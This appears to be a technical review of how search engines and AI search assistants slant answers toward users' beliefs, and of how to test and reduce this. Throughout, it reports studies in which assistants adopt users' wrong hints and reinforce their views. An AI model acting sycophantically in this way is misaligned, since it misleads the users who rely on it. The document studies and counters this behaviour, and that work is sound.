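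Users often slant their own queries without meaning to. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied this in 21 experiments with 9,906 participants in total. In the first, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, such as nuclear energy and bitcoin, and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Between 9% and 34% of terms were slanted, depending on the topic, and the direction of the slant correlated with the person's belief, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24.

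Those relationships are weak, and most people's search terms were neutral. The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 other participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had chosen a term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.31. The searches therefore seem to reflect Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy more than a wish to be right.

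To test the effect of slanted results, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned search terms. For example, some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad" before giving their own opinion. Because the assignment was random, the two groups probably started with similar beliefs. After searching, their opinions differed in the direction of their search terms on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates and 1.39 for nuclear energy.

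The wording of the assigned search term might have influenced people directly, rather than through the results. Leung and Urminsky tested this by showing 251 people the same broad results for caffeine under three different search terms. They detected no difference in beliefs, so the effect in the main experiments must have come mostly from what Google returned.

In another experiment, participants wrote their own search terms, but a custom search engine secretly replaced them and showed each person results for either the "health benefits" or the "health risks" of the food or drink they had named. People who saw the benefits rated it as healthier than people who saw the risks did (an average of 4.30 against 3.62). Both groups found the results equally useful and relevant, so a product team that judges its search results by user satisfaction could miss the slant.

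These experiments gave everyone slanted results, but most people who chose their own search terms wrote neutral ones. So ordinary searching should have a smaller average effect than the differences between the assigned groups. The effect may still be large for the minority whose questions lean strongly one way.

The effect also appeared when Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT 3.5's answers to the slanted queries. Beliefs about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answer people had read. The answers explicitly acknowledged the opposing view, but this evidently did not stop them from moving readers in the direction of the question. Because of that acknowledgment, *DeepTRACE* would probably have scored them as balanced.

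A conversational interface may also change what people ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 people research a controversial topic, such as student loan forgiveness, and write a short essay on it. Participants used a conventional search page, a chatbot, or a chatbot with references, and had to make at least three queries. All three systems searched the same 47 documents on each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral.

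People who used conversational search wrote queries that leaned more towards their own views than people who used the search page did. The collection was nearly balanced between opposing views, so it can't account for the difference. Sharma and colleagues can't attribute the difference to the conversational format alone, however, because the search page matched words by their sound while the chatbots compared meanings. Early results may therefore have differed and influenced later queries.

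In a second experiment with 213 people, Sharma and colleagues gave the chatbot an opinion that either agreed or disagreed with the user's. Queries became even more slanted when the chatbot reinforced the user's view. This could turn a single slanted answer into a loop, because the user's next question starts from a firmer version of the same belief.

Leung and Urminsky tried to interrupt this process in two ways. Prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches had limited success. Changing the search system to return broader results led people to update their beliefs more, with both a custom search engine and an AI chatbot. These experiments covered the health effects of caffeine and the relationship between age and thinking abilities. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to help less on topics where people actively resist changing their minds.

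Changing people's beliefs more doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since people can also move away from a belief that was right. The experiments measured how far beliefs moved, and on questions such as future gas prices, nobody knew at the time which direction was correct. A builder who broadens the results on a factual question should therefore test whether users end up closer to the truth.

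## Designing a test of balanced evidence use

An audit of finished answers can show that an assistant leans one way, but not why. To find the cause, a team has to run the same question several times, changing one thing between runs, and record what the assistant searched for and read.

### The procedure

Suppose a company wants to test the search assistant that answers its employees' questions about refunds and other policies. It could proceed as follows.

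1. Collect questions. Most should have a single correct answer in the documents. For each of these, list the correct answer, the passages that support it and one plausible wrong answer. Add some settled questions that people often ask in a slanted way, and some questions that the documents leave open.
2. Fix everything that isn't under test: a saved copy of the documents, the search engine, the tools and their limits, the model version and its settings, and the program that reads the final answer.
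3. Before running anything, write down which comparisons will count and how many questions they need.
4. Run each single-answer question twice without a hint, once with a wrong hint and once with a correct hint. Start each run in a new conversation and shuffle the order of the runs.
5. Ask each settled or open question in two opposite wordings.
6. Log every run, sort the final answers by outcome, and compare each question with itself across conditions.

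The second run without a hint shows how many answers change by chance. A team that skips this run may blame the hint for changes that would have happened anyway.

The wrong and correct hints should differ only in the answer they suggest. Xiao and Yu's wrong hint was "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and their correct hint changed only the name, to Dagny Vantiel. To test whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, the team can use a wrong answer the model has given, as Pagadala and colleagues did. To compare several models, the team should give them all the same wrong answer.

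Opposite wordings of a question work best when their correct answers are also opposite. An employee might ask "Is the refund period longer than twenty days?" or "Is the refund period twenty days or shorter?" A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. On a debated policy, both questions should call for a conclusion ("Should cities ban bottled water?" and "Should cities keep allowing bottled water?") rather than reasons for one side.

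### What to log and how to sort the answers

| Record | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every query | Whether the hinted answer entered the search |
| Each results list, in order | Whether a supporting document surfaced |
| Opened documents and their versions | Whether the agent opened the current policy or an old one |
| The exact text placed in context | Whether the decisive lines reached the model |
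| Reason for stopping | Whether the agent chose to answer, hit a limit or met a technical fault |
| The complete final answer | Which outcome the run belongs to |

Technical faults need their own label, because an agent that tried to open counter-evidence but met a blocked page should not be counted as having avoided it. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates technical faults from faults in how an agent searches. The technical faults are dead links, pages that block automated readers and badly formed tool calls. The search faults include stopping too early, relying on previews and overlooking contradictions between sources.

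Every run gets one of five outcomes: the correct answer, the hinted wrong answer, another wrong answer, an abstention, or no usable answer. After a wrong hint, a correct answer counts as a correction. The team should report each outcome as a share of all runs it started, because an overall error rate doesn't show whether the system repeated a mistake, abstained or never finished.

### Testing on private documents

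Pagadala and colleagues propose a version of this test for internal search systems, though they have only tried its parts on a public benchmark. For each question, the team running the test lists the supporting passages that the person asking has permission to read. It runs the question with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. It then repeats both runs with search results it controls, and again with the decisive passage placed directly in context. The saved index, permissions, tools, model settings and the program that reads the answers stay the same throughout.

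The team can then examine four possible faults in turn:

- If the permitted documents don't appear in the results, the queries, the index or the ranking needs work.
- If they appear but their text doesn't reach the model, the agent may not be opening them, or the system may be cutting out the relevant part.
- If the text reaches the model and the earlier wrong answer still lowers accuracy, the model is misusing the evidence.
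- If the run ends without an answer, the team should look at the limits and the rule for stopping.

Permissions determine which documents count toward recall, as well as which ones the agent may retrieve. Suppose five documents support an answer, but the employee is allowed to read only three, and the agent finds those three. Its recall is 100%, because it was right to leave out the other two. A team that divides by five would report 60% and might expose confidential files to raise the score.

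### Controls that catch a system with a fixed habit

With wrong hints alone, a system can do well by distrusting everything its users say. The table shows how five imaginary systems would behave.

| System | Adopts wrong hints | Accuracy with correct hints | Settled questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence | Rarely | Rises | One conclusion | Both sides |
| Ignores the user | Never | Unchanged | One conclusion | Both sides |
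| Rejects every suggestion | Never | Falls | Opposes the wording | Opposes the wording |
| Agrees with every suggestion | Always | Rises | Follows the wording | Follows the wording |
| Always reports two sides | Never | Unchanged | Both sides | Both sides |

Four of the five systems adopt few or no wrong hints, but only one of those four weighs the evidence and uses what its users know. The test therefore also needs correct hints to identify the systems that ignore or reject suggestions, settled questions to identify the one that always reports two sides, and open questions to identify any system that always chooses one.

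An assistant can ignore the user's hints without losing accuracy on questions it can answer alone, so the test must include questions it usually gets wrong without help but could confirm if given a candidate answer. An assistant that ignored hints would have missed the gains in the search runs of Pagadala and colleagues, where a correct hint raised accuracy from 29% to 46% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 34% for Nemotron.

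A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the agent checked the user's suggestion. Accuracy rose by 17 points for Qwen3.5 and 21 for Nemotron, but the share of runs in which the agent opened a gold document rose by only 7 and 3. Some of the extra correct answers may have come from previews or other documents, but many probably came from the agent taking the user's word. To distinguish checking from copying, the team should count how often the supporting text was in context before the agent agreed, and compare that with how often it accepts wrong suggestions.

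The team also has to decide, without asking the model under test or a similar one, which questions are settled. For a medical claim, it could rely on a systematic review, and for a company rule, it could ask the department that wrote it.

### Invented worlds or real pages

Models can't answer questions about invented worlds from memory, and every document comes already labelled. Checking the material also takes little work. Xiao and Yu had one model answer each question from the supporting documents alone, to confirm that the question was answerable. They also had three models look for inconsistencies, and replaced six flagged worlds.

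Invented documents can contain clues that real ones don't. Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 4.5 pairs of texts from opposite sides, without the question, and asked which one belonged to an unnamed class. It did little better than guessing in the worlds for two experiments, at 53% and 59%. In the worlds for testing users' guesses, it was correct only 7% of the time, which means that it separated the two sides in 93% of pairs but reversed the labels. The separate vocabularies that make searches easy to classify may therefore also let a model choose a side by its style.

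Real pages resemble what users' searches return: long texts of mixed quality, from sources that often copy one another. But people have to label them, and the model may have seen them in training. They also change or disappear, though saving them in a fixed collection prevents changes between runs. A team that can run both kinds of test should use invented worlds to find the stage at which a system fails, and saved real pages to measure how often it fails there in practice.

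### Supplied evidence or live search

Giving the model a fixed set of passages tests only how it reads. Each run takes one reply instead of many rounds of searching, and two runs can use exactly the same text. But a system that reads well may still fail its users because it never finds the right page.

Live search tests the whole system, but a small difference in the first query can change everything that follows, so the results vary more and are harder to explain. On the open web, the pages and their ranking may also change between the two runs of a pair.

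The two methods are most useful when run on the same questions. If a wrong hint lowers accuracy by 12 points with live search but by only 1 point with supplied passages, the main fault is probably in how the model searches or when it stops. If accuracy falls by 12 points with both, better search results are unlikely to help much. The supplied passages must contain everything needed to reach the answer, not just the answer.

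### String matching or a model as judge

A program that looks for the correct answer in the response takes little compute and scores the same response the same way every time. It fails when a correct answer takes an unexpected form. In one set of runs, Pagadala and colleagues reviewed 12 responses that their program had marked wrong, and six gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students" where the answer key had "115".

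String matching also can't easily recognise an abstention. Xiao and Yu wrote 330 test answers whose correct grades they knew in advance. Their matching program graded 63.3% correctly, partly because it had no way to record an abstention. All seven language models they tried as judges graded at least 96.7% correctly, and six made no mistakes.

Those test answers followed 11 fixed patterns, so real responses may be harder to grade. Software errors can also affect a judge's grades. Xiao and Yu found that their system had sent the judge only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. Regrading the 342 affected records in full changed 35 grades.

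The most important requirement for a judge is that its error rates stay the same across conditions. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time with or without a wrong hint. If the judge rejects 5% of its correct answers without the hint and 15% with it, measured accuracy falls from 66.5% to 59.5%, and the team reports a 7-point effect that doesn't exist. A team should therefore have people grade a sample of responses from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from, and use those grades to compare the judge's error rates across conditions.

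Human graders need the reference answer and its supporting passages. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) found that people who researched a system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### How many questions the comparison needs

In a paired comparison, only the questions whose result changes carry information about the hint. Let a be the share of questions that go from right to wrong when the hint is added, and b the share that go from wrong to right. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives a calculation by Connor for this case. At 5% significance and 80% power, the number of questions is approximately

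n = [(1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)) / (a − b)]².

At five per cent significance, the test would falsely detect an effect about one time in twenty if the hint had none. At eighty per cent power, it would detect a real effect of the stated size four times in five.

If the hint turns 20% of questions from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, then a + b is 0.25 and a − b is 0.15:

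n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.477) / 0.15]² ≈ 85.

With 6% and 3%, a + b is 0.09 and a − b is 0.03:

n = [(1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.298) / 0.03]² ≈ 780.

The net effect is a fifth as large, and the team needs about nine times as many questions. A simpler formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives nearly the same results, about 80 and 777 questions.

Both kinds of effect occur in practice. When Pagadala and colleagues added a confident earlier answer to complete evidence, Nemotron lost 19.5% of questions and gained 3.4%, close to the larger example. Gpt-oss lost 3.4% and gained 1.4%. Detecting an effect as small as the one on gpt-oss with 80% power would take about 930 questions, and the whole benchmark has only 830. With the 493 questions they had, the chance of detecting it was only slightly better than even.

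Significant results from small tests also overstate the true difference, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulated comparison of two models in which a test with 500 items had about 25% power. With 2,000 items, power was nearly 80%, and significant results overstated the true difference by only about 10% on average.

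If the team tests ten models and divides the 5% significance level among them, it needs 145 questions instead of 85. It also needs more questions when some share a topic, because they provide less information than independent ones. With five questions per topic and a correlation of 0.1 within each topic, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4, so 85 becomes 119. The multiplier can be far larger. For one pair of models on a benchmark divided into 14 subjects, Kotawala's requirement rose from 432 questions to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mainly from particular subjects.

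Ordinary sample-size calculators can mislead here because many assume two separate groups of questions. Kotawala shows that a common way of adapting their output to paired data gives about half the required number of questions, such as 515 instead of 1,028.

Running each question several times helps when a model's answers vary from run to run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that predicts how much the smallest detectable effect shrinks as the number of answers per question grows. Repetition reduces only the randomness within each question, though, so treating 85 questions run three times as 255 separate questions would make the result look more certain than it is.

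A nonsignificant result isn't enough to show that a hint does no harm. Xiao and Yu decided beforehand to call two conditions equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy stayed within 5 points of zero. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 met that standard for wrong hints. Sonnet 5 narrowly missed it because its interval extended to a 5.05-point gain in accuracy. If chance alone changes 10% of answers, the test needs about 340 questions to have an 80% chance of passing a system that the hint doesn't affect.

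### Reading a set of results

Here are invented results for the company's assistant on 200 single-answer questions. The planted answer is the wrong answer the team chose for each question, so the assistant can give it by chance even when nobody has suggested it.

| Outcome | No hint | No hint, repeated | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 140 | 138 | 116 | 158 |
| Planted wrong answer | 6 | 7 | 34 | 5 |
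| Another wrong answer | 26 | 27 | 14 | 17 |
| Abstained | 18 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| No usable answer | 10 | 9 | 20 | 8 |
| *Opened a supporting document* | 152 | 150 | 149 | 165 |

The team also counts how many questions changed, since the totals don't show this. Between the two runs without a hint, 11 questions went from right to not right and 9 went the other way. With the wrong hint, 34 went from right to not right and 10 went the other way. The number of questions lost roughly tripled, while the number gained stayed about the same. Accuracy fell by 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18.

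McNemar's test, the standard test for such pairs, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 if each changed question were equally likely to go either way. That probability is less than one in a thousand. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version of the test. The traditional "exact" version is too cautious. Averaged over their examples with a 25-point difference, it needed 49 pairs for 80% power, compared with 43 for mid-p.

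Suppose that, of the 34 lost answers, 19 changed to the planted answer, 4 changed to another wrong answer, 3 became abstentions and 8 were unusable because the run did not finish. Adoption of the planted answer then accounts for just over half of the loss, and unfinished runs account for nearly a quarter. An instruction to distrust the user might reduce adoption but would probably not help the unfinished runs.

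The planted answer was adopted in 28 more runs, but correct answers fell by only 24, because the planted answer sometimes replaced a different wrong answer. Reporting only the rise in adoption would therefore overstate the loss of accuracy.

The assistant opened a supporting document about as often with the wrong hint as without it, so most of the harm probably came after that step. Before blaming the model's judgment, the team should check in the log that the decisive lines reached its context. With the correct hint, the assistant gave 18 more right answers and opened a supporting document in 13 more runs, so it doesn't simply ignore its users.

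### How the results can mislead

- Counting abstentions as errors can make a cautious system look sycophantic. If the documents don't settle a question, or the employee may not read the ones that do, abstaining is correct. Where decisive evidence was in context, abstaining is a failure, but it does less harm than a confident wrong deadline. The team should score the two situations separately.
- Counting mentions as adoption punishes good explanations. An assistant that says the deadline is fourteen days and that the thirty-day rule has expired has mentioned the wrong answer in order to reject it. To avoid the false counts that Xiao and Yu found in their adoption figures, the judge should record which answer the response commits to.
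- Dropping unusable runs can hide part of an effect. In the invented results, the wrong hint doubled them from 10 to 20. Without them, accuracy would be 74% and 64%, and the loss would shrink from 12 points to 9. A team can measure the uncertainty by filling in the missing results in the most and least favourable ways. For Fable 5, which returned many more empty responses without a hint than with one, Xiao and Yu found that the true effect of the wrong hint could lie anywhere from a 17-point loss to a 30-point gain.
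- A judge may share the tested model's bias. If both find the same wrong answer plausible, the judge may accept it, and the test will understate the problem. Xiao and Yu used judges from a different model family than the agent. Pagadala and colleagues also kept the name of the model and the condition out of the judge's prompt. Neither measure guarantees independence, since models from different companies can learn the same misconception. Giving the judge the reference answer reduces the risk, and human grading of a sample can show how much remains.
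- The model may know the benchmark's answers from training. It can then resist a wrong hint without using the documents at all, and the team will credit it with careful reading. Asking every question without documents identifies many of these cases. Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong, as Pagadala and colleagues did, leaves each model with a different and harder set. A team can instead keep all the questions and report the ones the model already knew separately. The check isn't perfect, because a model may fail to recall an answer when asked directly and still recognise it on a page.

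## Changing prompts, retrieval and stopping rules

A team that knows which stage of its assistant goes wrong can often fix it without retraining the answering model. An instruction can change how the assistant searches and what it concludes, reranking and filtering change which documents it sees, and a stopping rule changes when it answers. The same fix can help one model and harm another, as an experiment with two short instructions shows.

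### Two instructions, six models

Xiao and Yu repeated the runs in which a user suggests a wrong answer, this time with one sentence added to the agent's instructions. In the "seek disconfirming evidence" version, they told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. In the "read both sides" version, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points from runs with the same wrong hint but no added instruction.

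| Model | Seek disconfirming: opened counter-evidence | Seek disconfirming: accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
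| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |

The wrong hint had not harmed Sonnet 4.6, so there was nothing to repair. Sol and Luna had been searching for the hinted name. When told to seek disconfirming evidence, they again found the documents they had been missing, and Sol regained 40 of the 42 points it had lost. Telling them to read both sides helped about half as much, probably because an agent can follow that instruction by opening one page if its search results name only one candidate.

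Qwen3-Next mainly failed by not opening counter-evidence. Instructing it to seek disconfirming evidence raised accuracy by 23 points, while "read both sides" had no detectable effect, even though it seems like the natural remedy. Knowing which stage fails therefore narrows the choice of instructions but doesn't determine which one will work.

GLM-5 already opened counter-evidence in about three-quarters of runs, so its 30-point gain must come mostly from how it used those pages. The gain is larger than the 21 points it had lost because of the hint, which suggests that the instruction also fixed errors unrelated to the hint. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often, which offset the drop the hint had caused, yet its accuracy fell by another 10.5 points (interval 4.1 to 16.8) for reasons the experiment doesn't identify.

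Judged by pages opened, the first instruction looks like a modest success for MiniMax and a failure for GLM-5, but its effect on accuracy was the reverse. The opening rate helps to locate a fault, but using it as a target rewards an agent for opening pages that it then misreads or ignores. The accuracy of the final answers is a better basis for choosing instructions, and the opening rate can be used to explain the result.

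Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and the hint was always wrong. A team should therefore repeat them with correct hints before adopting either instruction.

The instructions add almost no text, but any extra searches have to fit within the same eight calls. When one side has little good evidence, the instructions can also mislead an agent into treating a weak page for that side as equal to a strong one.

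### A separate challenger

A builder can also use a separate model call to challenge the leading explanation. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, did this for technical faults, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start. This call proposes an observation that would weaken the leading explanation, and the system asks the user about it. The observation doesn't count as evidence until the user confirms it, and an answer of "I don't know" doesn't change the explanations.

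On 100 cases from technical forums, scored from 0 to 100, the full system averaged 79.2, compared with 74.0 without the challenger. It asked 5.2 questions per case, while a simpler questioning agent asked 3.7 and scored 72.8. In ten cases where the user offered a plausible but wrong guess, the average fell from 80 to 76, and the system chose the user's wrong cause twice. The system questions a simulated user instead of searching documents, so a search agent may benefit less.

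Considering more explanations did not by itself produce better answers. An agent that recorded 21 candidate causes per case scored 61.5, while a model that answered immediately scored 67.3. If the user can't supply the observation that would distinguish two causes, the challenger can only leave both open.

### Testing a claim in both directions

Instead of relying on the model to look for the other side, a program can put the question both ways. Wang, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification*, built a system called CIBER that does this after retrieval:

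1. It searches for papers related to the claim.
2. For each paper, it asks a model whether the claim is true according to that paper, in more than one wording.
3. It also asks whether the claim is false, again in more than one wording.
4. It reverses the answers to the "false" questions and combines everything into a verdict of support, refute or neutral.

The test used 240 real and synthetic abstracts on the claims that human activity causes climate change and that vaccination causes autism. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 51.9% with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation to 66.7% with CIBER, and GPT-4's rose from 56.3% to 66.7%.

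Most of that gain came from rewording and repeating the "true" questions, which alone gave accuracies of 64.8% and 66.0%. Asking whether the claim was false added little, and with only the "false" questions, both models did worse than the ordinary system. One cause was that GPT-3.5 sometimes replied "Yes" and then explained that the claim was not necessarily false, but the program counted the "Yes". For negated questions, labels such as "supports" and "refutes" would be safer than yes-or-no answers.

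CIBER needs no extra searches, but it used 40 model calls per abstract, with two wordings in each direction and ten repeats of each wording. It also can't correct a search that returns only supporting papers, because asking whether each one refutes the claim won't find a trial that does.

A builder who wants opposing evidence has to run a second query, which doubles the number of searches. The second query should describe what that evidence would contain, such as "trial found no effect of supplement X on colds". Adding "not" to the first query leaves most of the words unchanged, so the engine may return the same pages.

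### Reserving places for each side

A reranker can be prompted to favour each side of a debate in turn. *ConQRet* (2024) ran a keyword search on a controversial topic, then told GPT-4o-mini to reorder the results and prefer documents that supported one stance. The goal was a persuasive argument for that stance, so a balanced answer would need one reranking per side and a further step to weigh the sides against each other.

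*Factual Yet One-Sided* tests a method that needs less computation. The search returns 50 documents, and a small classifier labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system takes the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one. If a group has too few documents, the system looks further down the list. It also instructs the answering model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides and not to trust a document because it is long or forcefully worded.

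The test used 210 questions on 42 controversial topics. The researchers added documents to the collection that were factually accurate but argued for only one side, up to about 19% of the debate documents on a topic. A judge scored each answer +1 if it was in favour, −1 if it was against and 0 if it was neutral. These are the average scores for Claude Opus 4.8 at the highest level:

| Method | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
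|---|---|---|
| Top five documents | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Reserved places | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Reserved places, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

Reserving places produced most of the improvement, since an instruction can't add evidence that the model never receives. Choosing documents that differ from one another was a poor substitute, because five documents can use different arguments and still all take the same side. When the added documents took the opposing side, this method let in slightly fewer of them than reserved places did, but the answers leaned further toward that side (−0.148).

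An average near zero doesn't show that each answer is balanced, because a hundred answers in favour and a hundred against also average zero. A run without added documents provides more direct evidence, as a judge's rating for coverage of arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. The ratings for source support and accuracy did not detectably change.

The method adds no searches or calls to the large model, which still reads five documents. Classifying 20 documents takes about 0.09 seconds on a GPU or 0.95 seconds on a CPU, compared with about 6 seconds to write the answer. The classifier mislabelled at least one of the five documents for between 23% and 31% of questions.

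The method has two weaknesses when one side has little good evidence. If the top 50 results don't contain enough documents for each group, the system fills the empty places with the next highest-ranked documents, which may come from the dominant side. The system doesn't tell the answering model when this happens, so a builder should tell the model which side lacked documents. If the weaker side has two documents, even poor ones, they get as much space as the other side's best two. On a settled question such as whether vaccines cause autism, that produces false balance, so the system has to decide which questions are open before it reserves places.

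### Ranking evidence for a mistaken user

For questions with a known answer, a reranker can learn which passages lead a model to that answer even if the user is mistaken. CoRM-RAG, the method in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trains such a reranker without changing the search engine or the answering model.

Training starts with about 10,000 questions whose answers are known. A language model rewrites each one five times, adding a false premise, a false background belief or an unrelated remark. The question of who runs Apple, for example, becomes one from a user who thinks Steve Jobs still does. The system then searches with the original and the rewritten questions. A second model, the teacher, answers every rewritten version with one retrieved passage at a time, and each passage gets a score:

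score = rewritten versions answered correctly / all rewritten versions

A passage that leads to the right answer in four of five versions scores 0.8. A small reranker learns to predict this score from the question and the passage. During training it compares a useful passage from the original search with useless ones that the slanted questions brought in.

The main test used 3,610 questions, with slants written by a different model. Qwen3-8B answered them from passages chosen by each reranker.

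| Reranker | Neutral questions | Altered questions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.1% | 40.9% | 0.21 s |
| Trained on the altered questions, judging one passage at a time | 54.3% | 48.0% | 0.21 s |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 51.0% | about 20 s |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 0.215 s |

CoRM-RAG's 11.7-point lead over the standard reranker on altered questions overstates its protection against slanted wording, because it also leads by 7.8 points on neutral questions. CoRM-RAG was trained on the same family of questions as the test, while the standard reranker was trained on another dataset. The drop caused by the altered wording is a better measure, and it was 5.2 points for the standard reranker and 1.3 for CoRM-RAG. A third of the altered questions contained only an unrelated remark, so even this comparison doesn't measure only the effect of mistaken beliefs.

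A useless passage can also get a high score, because the teacher may be able to answer correctly without it. Subtracting how often the teacher answers correctly without any passage would reduce this problem.

Once trained, the reranker takes hardly more time to run than a standard one, but training requires the teacher to answer each question many times. The reranker also needs a large pool of passages. Increasing the pool from 10 to 100 raised accuracy by 8.7 points. For 882 of the 3,610 questions, none of the first 100 passages contained the answer, so no reranker could have brought it to the top. Those questions need a better query or a better collection.

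### Removing or condensing documents

The same scores can serve as a filter. CoRM-RAG can drop every passage below a threshold, and abstain if none remains. On the altered questions, abstaining on the least certain fifth raised accuracy among the remaining answers from 52.6% to 62.0%, and answering only half raised it to 78.0%. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

| Answered | Correct | Wrong |
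|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 80 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50 | 39.0 | 11.0 |

Abstaining on the first 20 questions avoids 17 wrong answers but loses 3 correct ones. Abstaining on the next 30 avoids about 19 more wrong answers but loses nearly 11 more correct ones, so the right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. These figures measure the value of abstaining, not how much the model gains when the filter drops only some of the passages.

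A filter shortens the text without extra searches, but it can remove all the evidence on one side of a dispute. If the only evidence against a claim is one small study, that study may score just below the threshold, leaving the model with only the supporting evidence. Testers can check for this by logging what the filter removes. The scores also depend on known answers, so they can't be used to decide which arguments to keep on an open question.

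Condensing keeps every document but shortens it. The copying remedy that Du and colleagues tested is the simplest form, and it helped a small model far more than GPT-4o. A model must still read all the original text in an extra pass, so only the final prompt is shorter. A summary can also omit the one sentence that limits a claim, such as one giving the date a refund policy expired. Exact quotations with their dates and sources are safer, particularly for a minority view that rests on a single page.

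None of this helps when an agent finds pages but doesn't open them. The system then has to put the passage in the model's context, as Pagadala and colleagues did.

### Separate readers for separate documents

When a model reads all the documents together, one well-supported answer can lead it to overlook another. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) give each document to a separate copy of the same model, which answers from that document alone. Another model call, the aggregator, collects the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The copies read the summary, then defend or revise their answers. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds unless it ends early.

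The method, MADAM-RAG, can keep several answers when a question is ambiguous. If the question is when Michael Jordan was born, it should give one year for the basketball player and another for the professor, and drop a false year from an altered page. It beat other retrieval methods by up to 15.8 points on a test of resistance to false documents and up to 11.4 points on ambiguous questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, the aggregator added 19 points on the false-document test and the repeated rounds added 5.3. A builder on a small budget could therefore try one round first.

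The number of model calls grows with both documents and rounds. With six documents and three rounds, the readers go through every document three times, which takes 18 calls, and the aggregator takes 3 more. An ordinary system takes one call.

Separate reading protects a lone document in the first round because its reader doesn't see the majority view, but this protection weakens once the reader receives the aggregator's summary. On a new set of 500 questions, all the ordinary methods did worse as support for the different answers became more uneven. MADAM-RAG reduced the loss but still left much room for improvement. If three pages copy one report, the report also gets three readers, none of which can see that the pages match. Merging copies before assigning readers would avoid this and reduce the number of model calls.

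Later designs change who argues and what they argue about. *Tool-MAD* (2026) uses two debaters, one searching a fixed collection and the other the live web, and a judge decides if they can't agree. This widens the search, but the debaters don't look for opposing sides, so both may return with the same one-sided evidence. *Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) cites findings that long debates drift from the original question. Its system finds the first step on which the agents conflict and has them debate only the reasoning up to that point. It accepts a correction only after checking it against the evidence, so it could reject a true correction that has little support.

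### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An agent may keep searching long after it has what it needs, or stop at the first page that states an answer. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) replaces the agent's decision about when to stop with a checklist. Before searching begins, a small model lists the facts the answer requires. After each search, a trained checker compares the new sentences with every item and labels each match full, partial or absent. Searching ends when every item has a full match.

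They tested the checklist on three sets of questions that require several facts, using an agent built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and limited to eight rounds. Without the checklist, the agent used all eight rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. The checklist cut the number of rounds by 17%, 18% and 2% on the three sets, and the tests ruled out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points. Checklists taken from the benchmarks' annotations cut rounds by 37%, 45% and 20%, so a large part of the possible reduction depends on writing a good checklist.

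A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, had the opposite problem and often stopped before covering the list. With lists written from the question alone, making it continue in those cases raised overall accuracy by 2.8 to 7.1 points. With the benchmark's lists, accuracy on the affected questions in one set rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Continuing all the way to the limit gave 31.1%, so the gain came from finding the missing facts and not from searching as long as possible.

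The agent made fewer searches, but the checker reads so much that the total text rose by about 5,000 to 8,500 tokens per question. The average time still fell from 47 seconds to 41 in a test with 100 questions. The rule rarely took effect when the agent searched a much larger collection, all of Wikipedia. There, the share of questions with a completed list fell from 67.6% to 6.4% on one set. Accuracy on the questions with a completed list was 39.1%, compared with 10.9% overall, so a completed list can still help to identify answers worth trusting.

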